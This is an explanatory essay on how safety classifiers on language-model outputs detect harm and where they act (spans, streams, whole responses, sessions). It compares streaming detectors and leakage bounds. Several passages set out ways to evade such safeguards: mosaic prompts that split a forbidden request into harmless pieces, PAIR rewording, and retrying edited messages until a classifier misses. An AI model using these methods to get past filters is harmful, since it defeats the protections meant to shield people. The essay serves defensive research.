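# At What Granularity Should Safety Interventions Act on Model Outputs?

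## How a safeguard on model outputs works and where it can act

A safeguard on model outputs is software that checks the text a language model writes and intervenes when it finds something harmful. Companies run these safeguards in addition to training the model to refuse, because clever prompts can defeat that training and it sometimes fails on ordinary requests too. The intervention can be as small as blanking out a phone number or as large as closing the conversation. Its size largely determines how much of a mostly harmless answer reaches the user, and how much harmful text gets through with it.

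### How a response comes into being

A language model repeatedly takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every *token* that could come next. Tokens are words or parts of words. In English, most tokens are whole words. Other languages need more tokens per word. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words.

Their textbook example starts from "So long and thanks for". The model gives *all* a probability of 0.44, *the* 0.33, *your* 0.15 and *that* 0.08. Software then *samples* one of these words, meaning it picks one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it picks *all*, the next distribution gives *the* 0.77 and *your* 0.17, so the text continues with "all the" about 34% of the time (0.44 × 0.77). Because sampling is random, the same prompt can produce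 different answers on different runs. Each token also becomes input for the ones after it, so changing one word early on can change the rest of the response.

*Streaming* means showing the response to the user token by token while the model is still writing it. The alternative is to send nothing until the response is complete, which can mean a tedious wait for long answers. OpenAI warns developers in *Streaming API responses* that streaming makes moderation harder, because a partial text is harder to evaluate than a whole one. The user may also have read the text before a safeguard removes it from the screen.

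### From a score to a flag

A *safety classifier* usually does the checking. It is a model that scores text for harm and flags text whose score passes a threshold. OpenAI's moderation model for developers returns a number between 0 and 1 for each category, such as harassment or self-harm, along with a yes-or-no field called "flagged". Most classifiers read text, but a *probe* is a small classifier that takes little compute to run and reads the main model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes to produce the next token.

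Classifiers make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a flag on harmless text, and a *miss*, or false negative, is harmful text that is not flagged. In Google's example of a spam filter, a false positive is a legitimate email in the spam folder. For output safeguards, OpenAI cautions that a model's refusal can cause a false positive because it discusses the harmful thing the model declined to do.

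Making a detector less sensitive reduces false positives but increases misses. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, measured this tradeoff with a detector that scores each token as it appears. Their system stops a response once the scores of *k* tokens have reached a threshold. With a low *k*, about 84% of the responses it stopped were harmful, and it missed about 1% of harmful responses. With a higher *k*, 98% of the responses it stopped were harmful, but it missed about 9% of harmful responses. Mistakes would make up a much larger share of stops in live traffic, where harm is rare, than in their dataset, where about 44% of responses were harmful.

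An operator can also choose a threshold based on how many refusals users will tolerate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on Anthropic's defence against prompts designed to defeat safeguards, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. At that rate, a service with ten million conversations a day would refuse ten thousand, most of them presumably harmless.

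### What the detector judges and what the safeguard changes

The *unit of detection* is the stretch of text the classifier judges, which can be a token, a sentence, a response or a conversation. *SentGuard* (2026) presents a detector that works on sentences and explains why. Checking at every token gives the earliest warning, but it takes one classifier call per token and often means judging half a phrase. A classifier that checks only the finished response has all the context but acts too late to interrupt the writing. *PGuard* (2026) adds that risk tends to show across phrases or passages rather than in isolated tokens. A phone number is an example, since no single digit of it is private.

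The *unit of action* is what the safeguard changes, removes or stops after a flag, and it can differ from the unit of detection. If a detector scores single tokens, for example, one token in the last message of a forty-message conversation might cross the threshold. With the same detector, the safeguard could then delete that word or end the whole conversation, depending on how the operator configured it.

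Commercial and open systems already separate detecting a problem from deciding what to do about it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier that labels the user's prompt and then every token of the response. The software around it uses the prompt's label to decide whether to interrupt the conversation. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* describes one detector for names, phone numbers and similar details, which the customer can set to block everything, mask the detail, or only report it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a user setting determines whether a flagged request to Claude Fable 5 goes to a different model or pauses the conversation.

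The two choices are not completely independent. A safeguard can always take a coarse action based on a fine-grained verdict, but it cannot cut out a phrase without knowing where the phrase is, and a score at every token may not provide that location. For example, the probes that Cunningham and colleagues trained estimate at each token whether the *whole exchange* is harmful, based on everything up to that token. A safeguard can use these scores to stop a response in time, but not to edit it.

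Moderators of human posts do not have this range of options. *Let Community Rules Be Reflected in Online Content Moderation* (2024) classifies their work by whether it happens before publication, after publication, or after a user complains. In all three cases the post is already complete, so moderators can remove it or leave it up but cannot influence what the author writes next. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) found that the first filters on model outputs were mostly the same tools that platforms used on user posts. These included hash matching, which compares a file's fingerprint with a list of known material and is of little use against new text. The operator of a language model controls the process that generates the text, and so can intervene before a sentence is written.

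### The actions on one sample response

Suppose a user asks what to do about a barking dog next door, and the model, left alone, would write this:

> Keep a log of the barking for two weeks, with dates and times. Then contact the dog's owner on 555-0142. A text to that number is friendlier than a knock on the door. If the barking goes on, send the log to the council's noise team.

This is ordinary advice with one problem in it. The number is private, and the neighbour never gave it to the user.

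*Span redaction* removes or masks part of a response and delivers the rest. AWS's filter replaces sensitive details with tags such as {PHONE}. AWS offers masking only for this kind of sensitive information. For other harmful content, *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists only blocking it or reporting it without blocking.

*Decoding-time steering* changes which tokens the model is likely or allowed to choose while it writes. Its strict form, *constrained decoding*, forbids some tokens. If a rule forbids the word *all* in the textbook example, the other three words share its probability, and *the* rises from 0.33 to 0.59. A gentler form, *classifier-guided generation*, raises or lowers the odds of tokens according to a classifier's score. Anthropic has deployed an elaborate set of classifiers, but its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*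 lists feeding their signals into text generation as future research.

*Regeneration* discards the response, or the end of it, and generates again. It is called *backtracking* when the system returns to an earlier point in the response rather than to the start. *Fallback* passes the flagged request to another, usually less capable, model. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent requests that its classifiers flagged for cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions.

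A *whole-response block* withholds the entire response, or stops it partway and treats the partial text as invalid. Developers who use Anthropic's models see the second form. The stream stops with a refusal code, and Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* requires them to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the refusal, or clear the history, before continuing the conversation.

*Session termination* ends a conversation so that the user cannot continue it. It may protect the user. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* describes a monitor that pauses or ends a conversation when a model acting on the user's behalf may have misread its instructions, for instance before it makes a destructive change. The user can sometimes resume a paused conversation, but not one that has ended.

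Here is what the person with the noisy neighbour would get from each action, assuming the detector catches the number before anything reaches the screen.

| Action | What the user receives |
|---|---|
| Span redaction | The full answer, with "Then contact the dog's owner on {PHONE}. A text to that number is friendlier than a knock on the door." in the middle |
| Decoding-time steering | "Keep a log of the barking for two weeks, with dates and times. Then contact the dog's owner in person, at a calm moment. If the barking goes on…" |
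| Regeneration | A new answer, probably with similar advice and possibly with the same number, so it needs a check of its own |
| Fallback | Another model's answer, perhaps a plainer one, ideally with a notice of the switch |
| Whole-response block | A notice that the answer is unavailable, and no advice |
| Session termination | A notice, and a conversation that accepts no further messages |

Redaction leaves "that number" referring to a tag. Steering avoids this because the model writes the later sentences to follow from the changed one, though a crude ban on digits might only produce "five five five, oh one four two". If the text streams straight to the user, however, the first sentence and some of the digits could be on screen before any of these actions begins. The default in OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* is to finish every check before showing anything, which delays the response.

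### Four criteria, and why they conflict

*Leakage* is harmful information that reaches the user despite the safeguard. *Coherence* is whether the remaining text still makes sense. *User workarounds* are ways people get past the safeguard, by rewording a request or starting over. *Evaluability* is how well outsiders can tell when the safeguard acted, what it changed and how capable the guarded model is.

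A more severe action generally reduces leakage from a single flagged response, but it can increase leakage over all traffic because its false positives do more harm. Masking a harmless number spoils a sentence, whereas ending a conversation over it can destroy an afternoon's work. An operator who means to end conversations will therefore want a high threshold, which leads to more misses. The same detector can trigger a mild action far more often.

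Users can work around even severe interventions too. Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end a chat as a last resort, but according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI can now terminate a conversation*, the user can immediately open a new chat or edit an earlier message and continue from there. With Fable 5, Anthropic advises users that editing a message before retrying often helps. This is reasonable advice for someone with a false positive, but an attacker can use the same method to find a wording that the classifier misses, and visible flags let the attacker see whether each attempt worked.

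Hiding the action removes that feedback for honest users and outside testers as well as for attackers. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Anthropic planned at the launch of Fable 5 to degrade answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing frontier language models, in a way that "will not be visible to the user". Researchers objected loudly because they could not have told a weak answer from a deliberately degraded one, and Anthropic made the safeguard visible within days. In a post from its developer account, Anthropic explained that it had first chosen an invisible safeguard because people can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be robust, while an invisible one can be narrower and raise very few false positives. The visible safeguard was easier to evaluate, but a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users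 might see more false positives, in which harmless requests are flagged, while the company refined its classifiers.

Visible actions still interfere with measurement. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, reports two scores that the testing firm Vals AI obtained for Fable 5 on a set of graduate-level science questions. Neither measures the ability of Fable 5 alone. The score was 93.18%, in second place, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions the safeguard diverted, and 55.56%, in 94th place, when each refusal counted as a failure.

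## Finding the smallest unit of text that carries the harm

A designer first has to work out what a safeguard would need to remove to eliminate the harm. In the answer about the barking dog, that is seven digits. Other harms are harder to isolate, and for some, no cut to a single response is enough.

When the harm is that someone learns a fact, the smallest unit of text to remove can be defined exactly. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, studied how outsiders infer a company's secrets from its public documents. Suppose passage A states a secret outright, while B and C together imply it. Deleting only A would still let a reader infer the secret from B and C, so the smallest sufficient deletion is A plus either B or C. Mathematicians call this a minimum hitting set. Rewording can also work. Al Ameen replaced "Board of directors" with "its senior governance" in a sentence about who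 approves a company's major decisions, and none of four language models could then recover the answer. For facts that appeared in only one place, such rewording took 40% less editing than deletion.

### Five cases

A leaked phone number takes up only a short span of text. Phone numbers are easy to find by their format, but a private number looks just like a public one. In 2025, a user asked Meta's assistant on WhatsApp for a train company's contact details and received a private person's number, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025). To catch that leak, a detector would have needed information about whose number it was.

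Sometimes the harmful span is the whole answer. When the Gizmodo reporter Matt Novak asked chatbots for his own phone number, ChatGPT gave him an old one. When he asked for another, it gave him the number of a different Matt Novak near Los Angeles. Grok, Claude and Perplexity refused to give a number. Removing the digits from ChatGPT's reply would have left Novak with about as much information as those refusals did.

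A slur in an otherwise sound answer may be a problem with one word, but toxicity can't always be traced to particular words. Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues (2022), in *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions*, had three people mark the toxic parts of each of about 11,000 online comments that earlier raters had judged toxic. The marked stretches averaged seven characters, and in the vast majority of comments they covered less than a fifth of the text. But in about 5,000 comments the raters agreed on no toxic part. One of these complained that people from Portland were moving to California and ruining the culture, and removing any one word would not make it civil. Some of the 5,000 reflect disagreement about what is toxic. When five people reread 87 of the comments, a majority found only 51 toxic.

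A slur can also be harmless. People who condemn a slur may have to quote it, and *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech (2024)* warns that software that can't tell quoting a slur from using it silences people arguing against hate speech. Members of the targeted group may have reclaimed the word, so the speaker's identity sometimes determines whether it is an insult, as *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias (2024)* points out. Deleting a slur from a chatbot's answer about the word's history spoils the answer without protecting anyone. If the model uses the word as an insult, deleting it is enough only when the rest of the sentence isn't demeaning.

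When a model copies a text, the harm comes from reproducing a long run of the original in its original order. Any three words of a novel probably occur elsewhere, and a review may reasonably quote a sentence. No single token carries the harm, and deleting every tenth word would leave a recognisable copy, so the safeguard has to break up most of the run. It needs the original for comparison to find where the run begins and ends. The copying can also extend across turns if a user keeps asking for the next page.

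The harm in a dangerous technical procedure usually belongs to the response as a whole, because it lies in how the steps fit together. In some responses, though, only one section is harmful. One prompt in FineHarm, the dataset that Li and colleagues built to train their token-level detector, asks for sorted numbers, a poem about the ocean, steps for breaking into someone's email, and a breakfast recipe, and the response supplies all four. A safeguard could remove the email section and leave the rest intact.

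Cutting *within* such a section is less reliable. Many of the steps are ordinary on their own, and a reader can often fill in a missing one. Deleting a crucial quantity might make the text useless to a novice but barely slow down an expert. The smallest harmful unit therefore depends partly on what the reader already knows.

When encouragement builds up over a long conversation, the harm is spread across turns. Suppose a user wonders whether to stop taking a prescribed medicine. The model calls the doubts understandable, later praises the user for trusting their own judgement, and forty messages on helps write a note explaining the decision to the family. A reviewer might approve each reply separately, and deleting any one of them would leave the overall push intact. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark (2026)* uses the term *direct harm* for a conversation in which a single message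 realises a harmful intent by itself, so a monitor can spot it without context. This conversation has no such message, and possibly no harmful intent either. The user has already read the earlier replies, so the safeguard can only change what comes next.

### How much of a harmful response is harmful

FineHarm is an attempt to label the harmful words in about 29,000 prompt-response pairs. Li and colleagues took responses from an existing dataset and had an uncensored model write more. They labelled each new response harmful or harmless by a majority vote of three moderation tools. A language model then split all the responses into sentences and labelled each sentence the same way. Li and colleagues discarded responses with inconsistent labels, such as a "harmful" response with no harmful sentences. Finally, they marked the content words in each harmful sentence, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives,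 but not function words such as "of".

In harmful responses to harmful prompts, this procedure marked 46.0% of sentences and 32.8% of words as harmful. These responses average 21 sentences, of which about ten are harmful, so a safeguard that cut every harmful sentence would remove roughly half the answer.

The share of words labelled harmful, 32.8%, depends partly on the labelling rule. If harmful sentences are about as long as the others, marking every word in them would have given a figure near 46%, while marking only the words that matter most would have given a much lower one. In the instruction to find the victim's email address, "find", "victim", "email" and "address" count equally as harmful under the rule. The 32.8% is therefore a poor guide to how much text a safeguard has to remove.

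The sentence share also depends on the labelling instructions. Li and colleagues told the labelling model to mark sentences that were "harmful or sensitive". Their example of a harmful sentence only announces that detailed steps for hurting a public figure will follow, so deleting it would leave the steps in place.

Li and colleagues also tried something close to the removal test. They asked GPT-4o-mini to make harmful responses harmless by deleting words, and counted the deleted words as harmful. One example in their instructions reduces a line about setting fire to vehicles to "in vehicles, such as cars, trucks, or boats." They rejected this method after reading the results. They also rejected a method that picked out words whose probabilities differed greatly between a safety-trained model and an uncensored one.

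Their content-word labels did produce a better detector, with an F1 score (which combines misses and false positives) of 97.9 out of 100, against 92.8 for a detector trained on the deletion labels. But this score measures how well the detectors sorted *whole responses* into harmful and harmless, which a detector can do well even if many of the words it learned from are harmless.

Harmful words appeared about evenly from the beginning of the responses to the end, so a safeguard cannot safely skip any part. Because this finding pools thousands of responses, it doesn't show whether harm is usually scattered within a single response. The distribution would look just as even if every response had one compact harmful block and its position varied between responses. We therefore don't know how often a single cut would be enough.

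Only 160 of FineHarm's 12,837 harmful responses answered a harmless prompt, so it also provides little evidence about accidental harm, as in the case of the dog owner's number. Each entry is a single prompt with a single response, so the dataset cannot show harm that accumulates over a conversation.

### Harmless pieces with a harmful sum

Sorting harms by unit assumes that the harm is somewhere in the text the safeguard can see. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that it may not be. They describe a safeguard as a function that lets a text through if it belongs to a set of permitted texts, and otherwise replaces it with a permitted one such as a refusal. A forbidden text *w* can consist of permitted pieces *e* and a structure *S* that fits them together:

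*w* = *S*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ)

A user who knows how the pieces fit together can ask for each one in a separate conversation and assemble them afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. For instance, the parts of a malicious program may all have legitimate uses. A safeguard can classify every response correctly by its own standard, and the user still ends up with the program. Here the smallest unit that carries the harm is the full set of pieces, which may exist together only on the user's computer.

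Pieces of personal information can also become sensitive when combined. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts (2025)* considers several AI agents that each hold harmless records. One might store the name that belongs to a customer number, and another the device that customer bought. Someone who questions the agents in turn can work out a sensitive fact that none of them stores.

A mosaic prompt works only if the user knows how the pieces fit together, a limit acknowledged in the 2023 paper. A user could assemble any text from the letters of the alphabet, but only by already knowing what it says. The attack is most worrying when the pieces are hard to get and easy to put together.

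The same paper has two broader results about filters that judge the meaning of a text. One rests on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computability theory, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it behaves in a forbidden way. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite, but virus detection shows how hard the task is in practice.

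Their other result does cover texts of limited length. An encrypted text is as harmful as the original if the reader has the key. Suppose a filter permits some texts and forbids others, and the model can apply any encoding the user describes. Then some encoding turns forbidden texts into permitted ones. A filter with access only to the output, and not to the user's keys, cannot rule out that a permitted text encodes a forbidden one, so it would have to forbid every text to guarantee that none gets through.

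This result concerns certainty, and it doesn't rule out filters that catch most harmful text most of the time. It also assumes a filter that sees very little context. Glukhov and colleagues say that the strict proof does not extend to safeguards that read the prompt together with the response, and they did not consider probes like those Cunningham and colleagues trained. Neither kind of safeguard solves the mosaic problem if it examines only one conversation at a time.

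*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment (2025)* reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion by considering how much computation a filter would need. It proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filtering prompts can be computationally intractable, and so can filtering outputs in some natural settings. Like the 2023 proofs, these results concern guarantees and do not predict how many ordinary attackers a given filter will stop.

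### Measuring what a response gives away

If a response can look harmless and still help an attacker, a yes-or-no verdict on it loses information. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose measuring how much closer the attacker gets to answering a forbidden question. Let *p*₀ be the probability that the attacker assigns to the correct answer before talking to the model, and *p*₁ the probability afterwards. The *impermissible information leakage* is

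*p*₁ × log(*p*₁ / *p*₀)

If an attacker's confidence in a forbidden answer rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × log 9, or about 1.98 with natural logarithms. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but the attacker still has almost no idea of the answer. The leakage is then only about 0.02, because the formula multiplies the logarithm by the final confidence. If a question has several forbidden answers, the formula adds up a term for each, and if the safeguard acts at random, Glukhov and colleagues average over its possible replies. Permissible answers do not count, so there is no added leakage if the attacker becomes confident of a harmless falsehood.

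This definition measures leakage across a whole series of exchanges. It also accounts for the missing quantity in the dangerous procedure, since the same detail can change a novice's beliefs a great deal and an expert's hardly at all. But it only covers harms that consist in learning something, and a slur or a stream of bad encouragement may reveal no forbidden fact.

Glukhov and colleagues tested the measure on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry that the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 had flagged. A small attacking model tried to get the answers from a larger model, with the same classifier screening prompts and responses. In one condition, the attacker used PAIR, an automated method for rewording a prompt until it gets past a model's defences. In the other, it asked a series of more innocent questions and combined the answers.

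| Attacking model | Subject | Leakage, combined answers | Leakage, PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Biology | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Llama-8B-Instruct | Biology | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Llama-8B-Instruct | Chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 |

Combining answers leaked more in all four comparisons, although the difference for Mistral in chemistry could easily be due to chance. It also set off fewer flags, averaging at most 0.34 per attack, in attacks that typically took six exchanges. Picking the right option in a quiz is much easier than carrying out a harmful act, so these numbers are better for comparing attacks than for judging how dangerous either one is.

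### The price in usefulness

An operator could try to limit the leakage from each exchange to a small amount ε. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the total leakage over *k* exchanges is then at most *k*ε plus a term for dependence between the replies, which vanishes in favourable cases. A long enough series of questions can therefore exceed any fixed limit on total leakage, even if each reply leaks no more than ε.

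They also construct a safeguard that stays within the allowance. It returns the model's real answer with probability *t* and an empty one otherwise, where *t* is ε divided by the largest expected leakage any single exchange could cause. Suppose this largest leakage is 0.5, and the operator wants to keep the total below 0.5 over 50 questions. Each exchange may then leak ε = 0.01, so the safeguard answers with probability 0.01 / 0.5, or 2% of the time. Honest users whose questions pass through it get 2% of the model's normal usefulness. This would be impractical for a real chatbot, and the paper offers the mechanism as an illustration.

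A more general theorem sets an upper bound on how much an honest user can learn under any safeguard that meets the limit. The bound is tightest where the honest user and the attacker want to know the same things, so a toxicologist would lose more than someone asking about a barking dog. An operator could spare most users by applying the limit only to sensitive subjects, but attackers who split up a request choose pieces that seem to belong to some other subject.

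Glukhov and colleagues compare this with the history of data privacy. Removing names from datasets seemed sufficient until researchers identified people from unusual combinations of the remaining details. Differential privacy replaced that approach with a mathematical limit on how much a data release can reveal about any one person, but it requires adding noise to the data. The comparison works well for the mathematics, but a privacy engineer at least knows whose records need protecting. A chatbot operator would have to list the forbidden questions in advance and guess what attackers already know.

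To work out how many attempts an attacker needs, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) later measured, in *Bits Leaked per Query*, how many bits each reply reveals about whatever the attacker wants to find out. The minimum number of queries is log₂(1/ε) divided by the bits per reply, where ε is the error the attacker will accept. At a tenth of a bit per reply and an acceptable error of 1%, the attacker needs at least 67 queries. Halving the leak doubles that number. Reducing the leak per reply is therefore most useful when something else limits how often one person can ask, or when the operator can connect the attempts, as *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) does by grouping related conversations.

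*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI (2025)* proposes a method that draws on several models and gives no answer when they agree too little. If some of the models are safe, an adversary can extract at most log(*R* + 1) bits beyond what the safe ones would reveal anyway, where *R* limits how much riskier the combined output may be. With *R* set to 7, the limit is three bits for a given prompt. The guarantee does not protect against a mosaic prompt whose pieces the safe models would supply themselves.

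Split requests also make it hard to say which message a detector should flag. The misuse-monitoring benchmark mixes the pieces of a harmful task with unrelated requests. A scoring rule that credits a flag on any piece would reward a detector for flagging the first one, when there may be nothing yet to distinguish the attacker from other users. The benchmark therefore also uses a stricter rule, which counts a flag only if it falls within a set window of the conversation.

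## Choosing when to check: before, during or after display

A flag is of little use once the user has read the text. An operator can run the detector on the finished response before anyone sees it, on the text as it streams, or on text already on the screen. This choice determines how long users wait and how much harmful text they can read before a redaction or block takes effect.

### Three arrangements

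A detector that checks the finished response before display has the whole text to analyze. The operator can still cut a phrase, have the model write a new answer or block the response, and the user never sees the draft. But the user has to wait for the whole answer. A model that writes 50 tokens a second needs 20 seconds for a 1,000-token answer, and the screen stays empty throughout. The delay hardly matters for a one-line reply or a report that arrives by email.

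If the detector checks the answer as it streams, the first words appear almost at once and the safeguard can still stop the rest. But the detector then has to assess unfinished text, and the safeguard can't quietly correct words the user has already seen.

The remaining option is to show all output and remove it if a later check flags it. Users have seen two chatbots do this. In February 2023, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote a list of destructive acts, including hacking into computers and spreading misinformation. The list then disappeared, and Bing displayed an apology saying it did not know how to discuss the topic. In January 2025, The Guardian reported that a chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek began answering a question about free speech in China, then replaced the answer with a suggestion to talk about maths,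 coding and logic.

Roose had read the list before it was withdrawn, so he could tell his readers what was on it. Withdrawal does little against leakage when the harmful part takes seconds to copy, as a phone number does. It does more when the harm grows with length, as when a model reproduces a book chapter, or when the text would otherwise stay in the conversation and influence later replies. Models usually write faster than people read, so a quick withdrawal may remove the last few sentences before the user reaches them. It can't keep the text from a program that records each token on arrival, as the programs of developers who build on a model do. The operator can only ask those developers to delete the output.

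Visibly withdrawing an answer has the advantage of giving outsiders evidence about how the system works. The vanishing answers suggested that DeepSeek's model could write about the subject and that a separate filter removed the text. A check before display would have hidden that evidence.

### Teaching a detector to judge unfinished text

Checking during streaming requires a detector that can judge an incomplete response, and a detector trained only on complete responses does this badly. Li and colleagues trained one on complete responses and then ran it at every token on the text generated so far. It flagged about 37% of harmless responses this way, even with the stopping rule that worked best for it, compared with about 7% when it judged complete responses.

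One remedy is to train detectors on unfinished text, but most public datasets record only whether a whole response is harmful. Copying a harmful response's label onto every token trains the detector to flag even harmless opening words such as "I" or "The". Developers have tried several ways to avoid this problem.

Li and colleagues' detector, the Streaming Content Monitor, learns from labels on the content words of harmful sentences. During training, a second scorer also judges the whole response, and a penalty ties the two together. Let *h* be the probability that the whole response is harmful and *m* the highest score of any single token. Training pushes this quantity towards 1:

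1 − *h* + *h* × *m*

If the response looks harmful (*h* = 0.9) but no token does (*m* = 0.1), the result is only 0.19. Raising *m* to 0.9 brings the result to 0.91, so the detector learns to find at least one harmful token in every harmful response. Without this penalty, the largest version caught 92.4% of harmful responses instead of 97.2%, although it flagged slightly fewer harmless ones.

All three sizes of the monitor reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmless and harmful responses) above 95 out of 100. On average, the monitor needed only the first 18% of a response's tokens. It stopped about half of the harmful responses within their first 10% and over 80% within their first 30%. One example response begins by saying that poaching is illegal and damaging, then continues with "However" and promises a step-by-step guide for people determined to do it anyway. The monitor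 detects such shifts, so it can stop a response before the first step appears.

Harmful responses in Li and colleagues' dataset average about 416 words, so 18% of a response is roughly 75 words, or a whole paragraph. The monitor also reads the user's prompt, and almost all the harmful responses in the dataset follow harmful prompts. A detector that flagged every response to a harmful prompt, without reading the response, would be right about 79% of the time. Some of the monitor's speed may therefore come from recognising harmful prompts.

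The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes how Alibaba's Qwen team located the point where a response turns harmful. The team cut each harmful response after every token and had several language models complete the cut text several times. A classifier judged the completions. If at least 85% were unsafe or controversial, a large language model judged the cut text alone, with instructions not to guess what might follow. This second test guards against models that complete almost any opening harmfully, which would make an innocent word look like the turning point. The first token flagged by both tests marked the boundary. The team labelled the tokens before it safe and gave that token and all later ones the label of the whole response.

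To test the resulting detector, Qwen3Guard-Stream, annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in each of 813 responses. The detector's first flag fell in that sentence in nearly 86% of cases. However, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues note in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) that the marked sentence was the first sentence of the response 91% of the time. A detector that flagged every response after two words would therefore have scored about 91%, and because all 813 responses were unsafe, false positives would not have lowered its score. The 86% figure is thus weak evidence of how well Qwen3Guard-Stream detects harm that begins late in a response.

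The Qwen team also tested the detector on 569 responses that included reasoning text, the working-out that some models produce before their final answer. This text is long and loosely structured, and the detector caught the unsafe content within 128 tokens in only about 66.8% of cases. At 50 tokens a second, 128 tokens take about two and a half seconds.

Kavumba and colleagues built StreamGuard, a detector that reads a partial answer and estimates how harmful the finished answer is likely to be. To produce each training target, they had four language models write four continuations each, used a classifier to score all 16 for harm between 0 and 1, and took the average. A boundary detector may find nothing harmful yet in the opening "To build a bomb, first you must", but StreamGuard's forecast is already high.

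StreamGuard's average F1 over six sets of responses was 81.9, a modest gain over the 80.4 of the Qwen3Guard-Stream model of the same size. A smaller Qwen3Guard-Stream model scored 81.0. The difference in timing was clearer. Of the 813 unsafe responses, StreamGuard flagged 92.6% by the end of the marked sentence and missed 4.9%, while Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 89.9% by that point and missed 7.9%. A detector that flagged everything would do even better on those measures, so Kavumba and colleagues also tested harmless responses worded like harmful ones. StreamGuard flagged 4.5% of them and Qwen3Guard-Stream 4.6%.

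The way the 16 scores are combined determines how sensitive the flagging is. When Kavumba and colleagues trained on the worst continuation instead of the average, the share of timely flags rose to 95.1%, but false positives on the harmless responses also rose, to 6.8%. Training on the mildest continuation lowered the two rates to 82.5% and 4.1%.

A forecasting detector can stop a response before it contains any harmful words. The operator wants this if the answer was heading for bomb-making instructions. But an outsider who reads the transcript can't evaluate whether the safeguard made a mistake, because the evidence would be in text that the model never wrote. The forecast also reflects how four other models would have continued, but the guarded model might have been about to add a warning or decline.

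Generating all those continuations is expensive. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ADTGuard*, avoid it by having the detector refine its own training targets. ADTGuard reads the guarded model's internal activations, as a probe does. It goes through the training data five times. On the first pass, every token of a harmful response has the target 1. On later passes, the target is

β + (1 − β) × *c*

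where *c* is the share of the total rise in risk that the detector had registered by that token on the previous pass. The weight β falls from 1 to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0. Suppose a fifth of the rise had occurred by token 50. The target for that token would be 0.6 on the second pass, and 0.2 once β reaches 0 if the share stays the same. In one harmful response that Wei and colleagues tracked, the average target over the opening quarter fell from 1 to 0.064.

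They compared this with keeping the target at 1 throughout, on a test set of 467 harmless and 533 harmful responses:

| Training targets | Harmless responses flagged | Harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 in harmful responses | 137 (29%) | 10 (2%) |
| Refined on each pass | 38 (8%) | 31 (6%) |

The refinement removed most of the false positives but tripled the misses. This might suit an operator who blocks whole responses better than one who only sends flagged responses for a second check. No person had marked where the harm began in these responses, so the experiment doesn't establish that ADTGuard finds that point correctly.

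In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) question whether streaming detectors need token labels. They argue that a classifier that judges complete responses must gather evidence as it reads, so a monitor can detect that evidence in the classifier's activations. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates activations into many distinct features, and select the features (typically 32) that best distinguish unsafe samples from safe ones. A weighted sum of these features scores each token. This method averaged an F1 of 84.3 on three public sets of responses, compared with 75.7 for the largest Qwen3Guard-Stream model and 74.5 for the Streaming Content Monitor. Its lead over the Qwen3Guard-Stream model came almost entirely from one set, where it scored 88.8 to that model's 61.7, and it was behind on another. The Streaming Content Monitor scored far higher on its own dataset than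 it did here, which suggests that a detector may perform much worse on unfamiliar traffic.

Fang and colleagues also had annotators mark the first unsafe token in 300 responses. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor tended to flag responses before that token, which the researchers attributed to overreaction to keywords. But all 300 responses were unsafe, so some of the early flags may have been correct forecasts. An early flag helps a safeguard that blocks the whole response, but would cause a safeguard that redacts a span to cut the wrong words.

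### How much text gets out

Even a detector that never errs leaves a gap between sufficient evidence and a stop. Suppose it checks every 32 tokens, a check takes 0.2 seconds, and the model writes 50 tokens a second. In the worst case, the evidence becomes sufficient one token after a check. The model completes the remaining 31 tokens of the interval, then writes another 10 while the next check runs. Counting the token that completed the evidence, 42 tokens get past the detector, or about 30 English words. In general, the maximum is

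interval between checks + writing speed × duration of a check

Halving the interval to 16 tokens lowers the maximum to 26 tokens but doubles the number of checks. At the original 32-token interval, the maximum rises to 72 tokens if the model writes 200 tokens a second, because it produces 40 tokens during each check.

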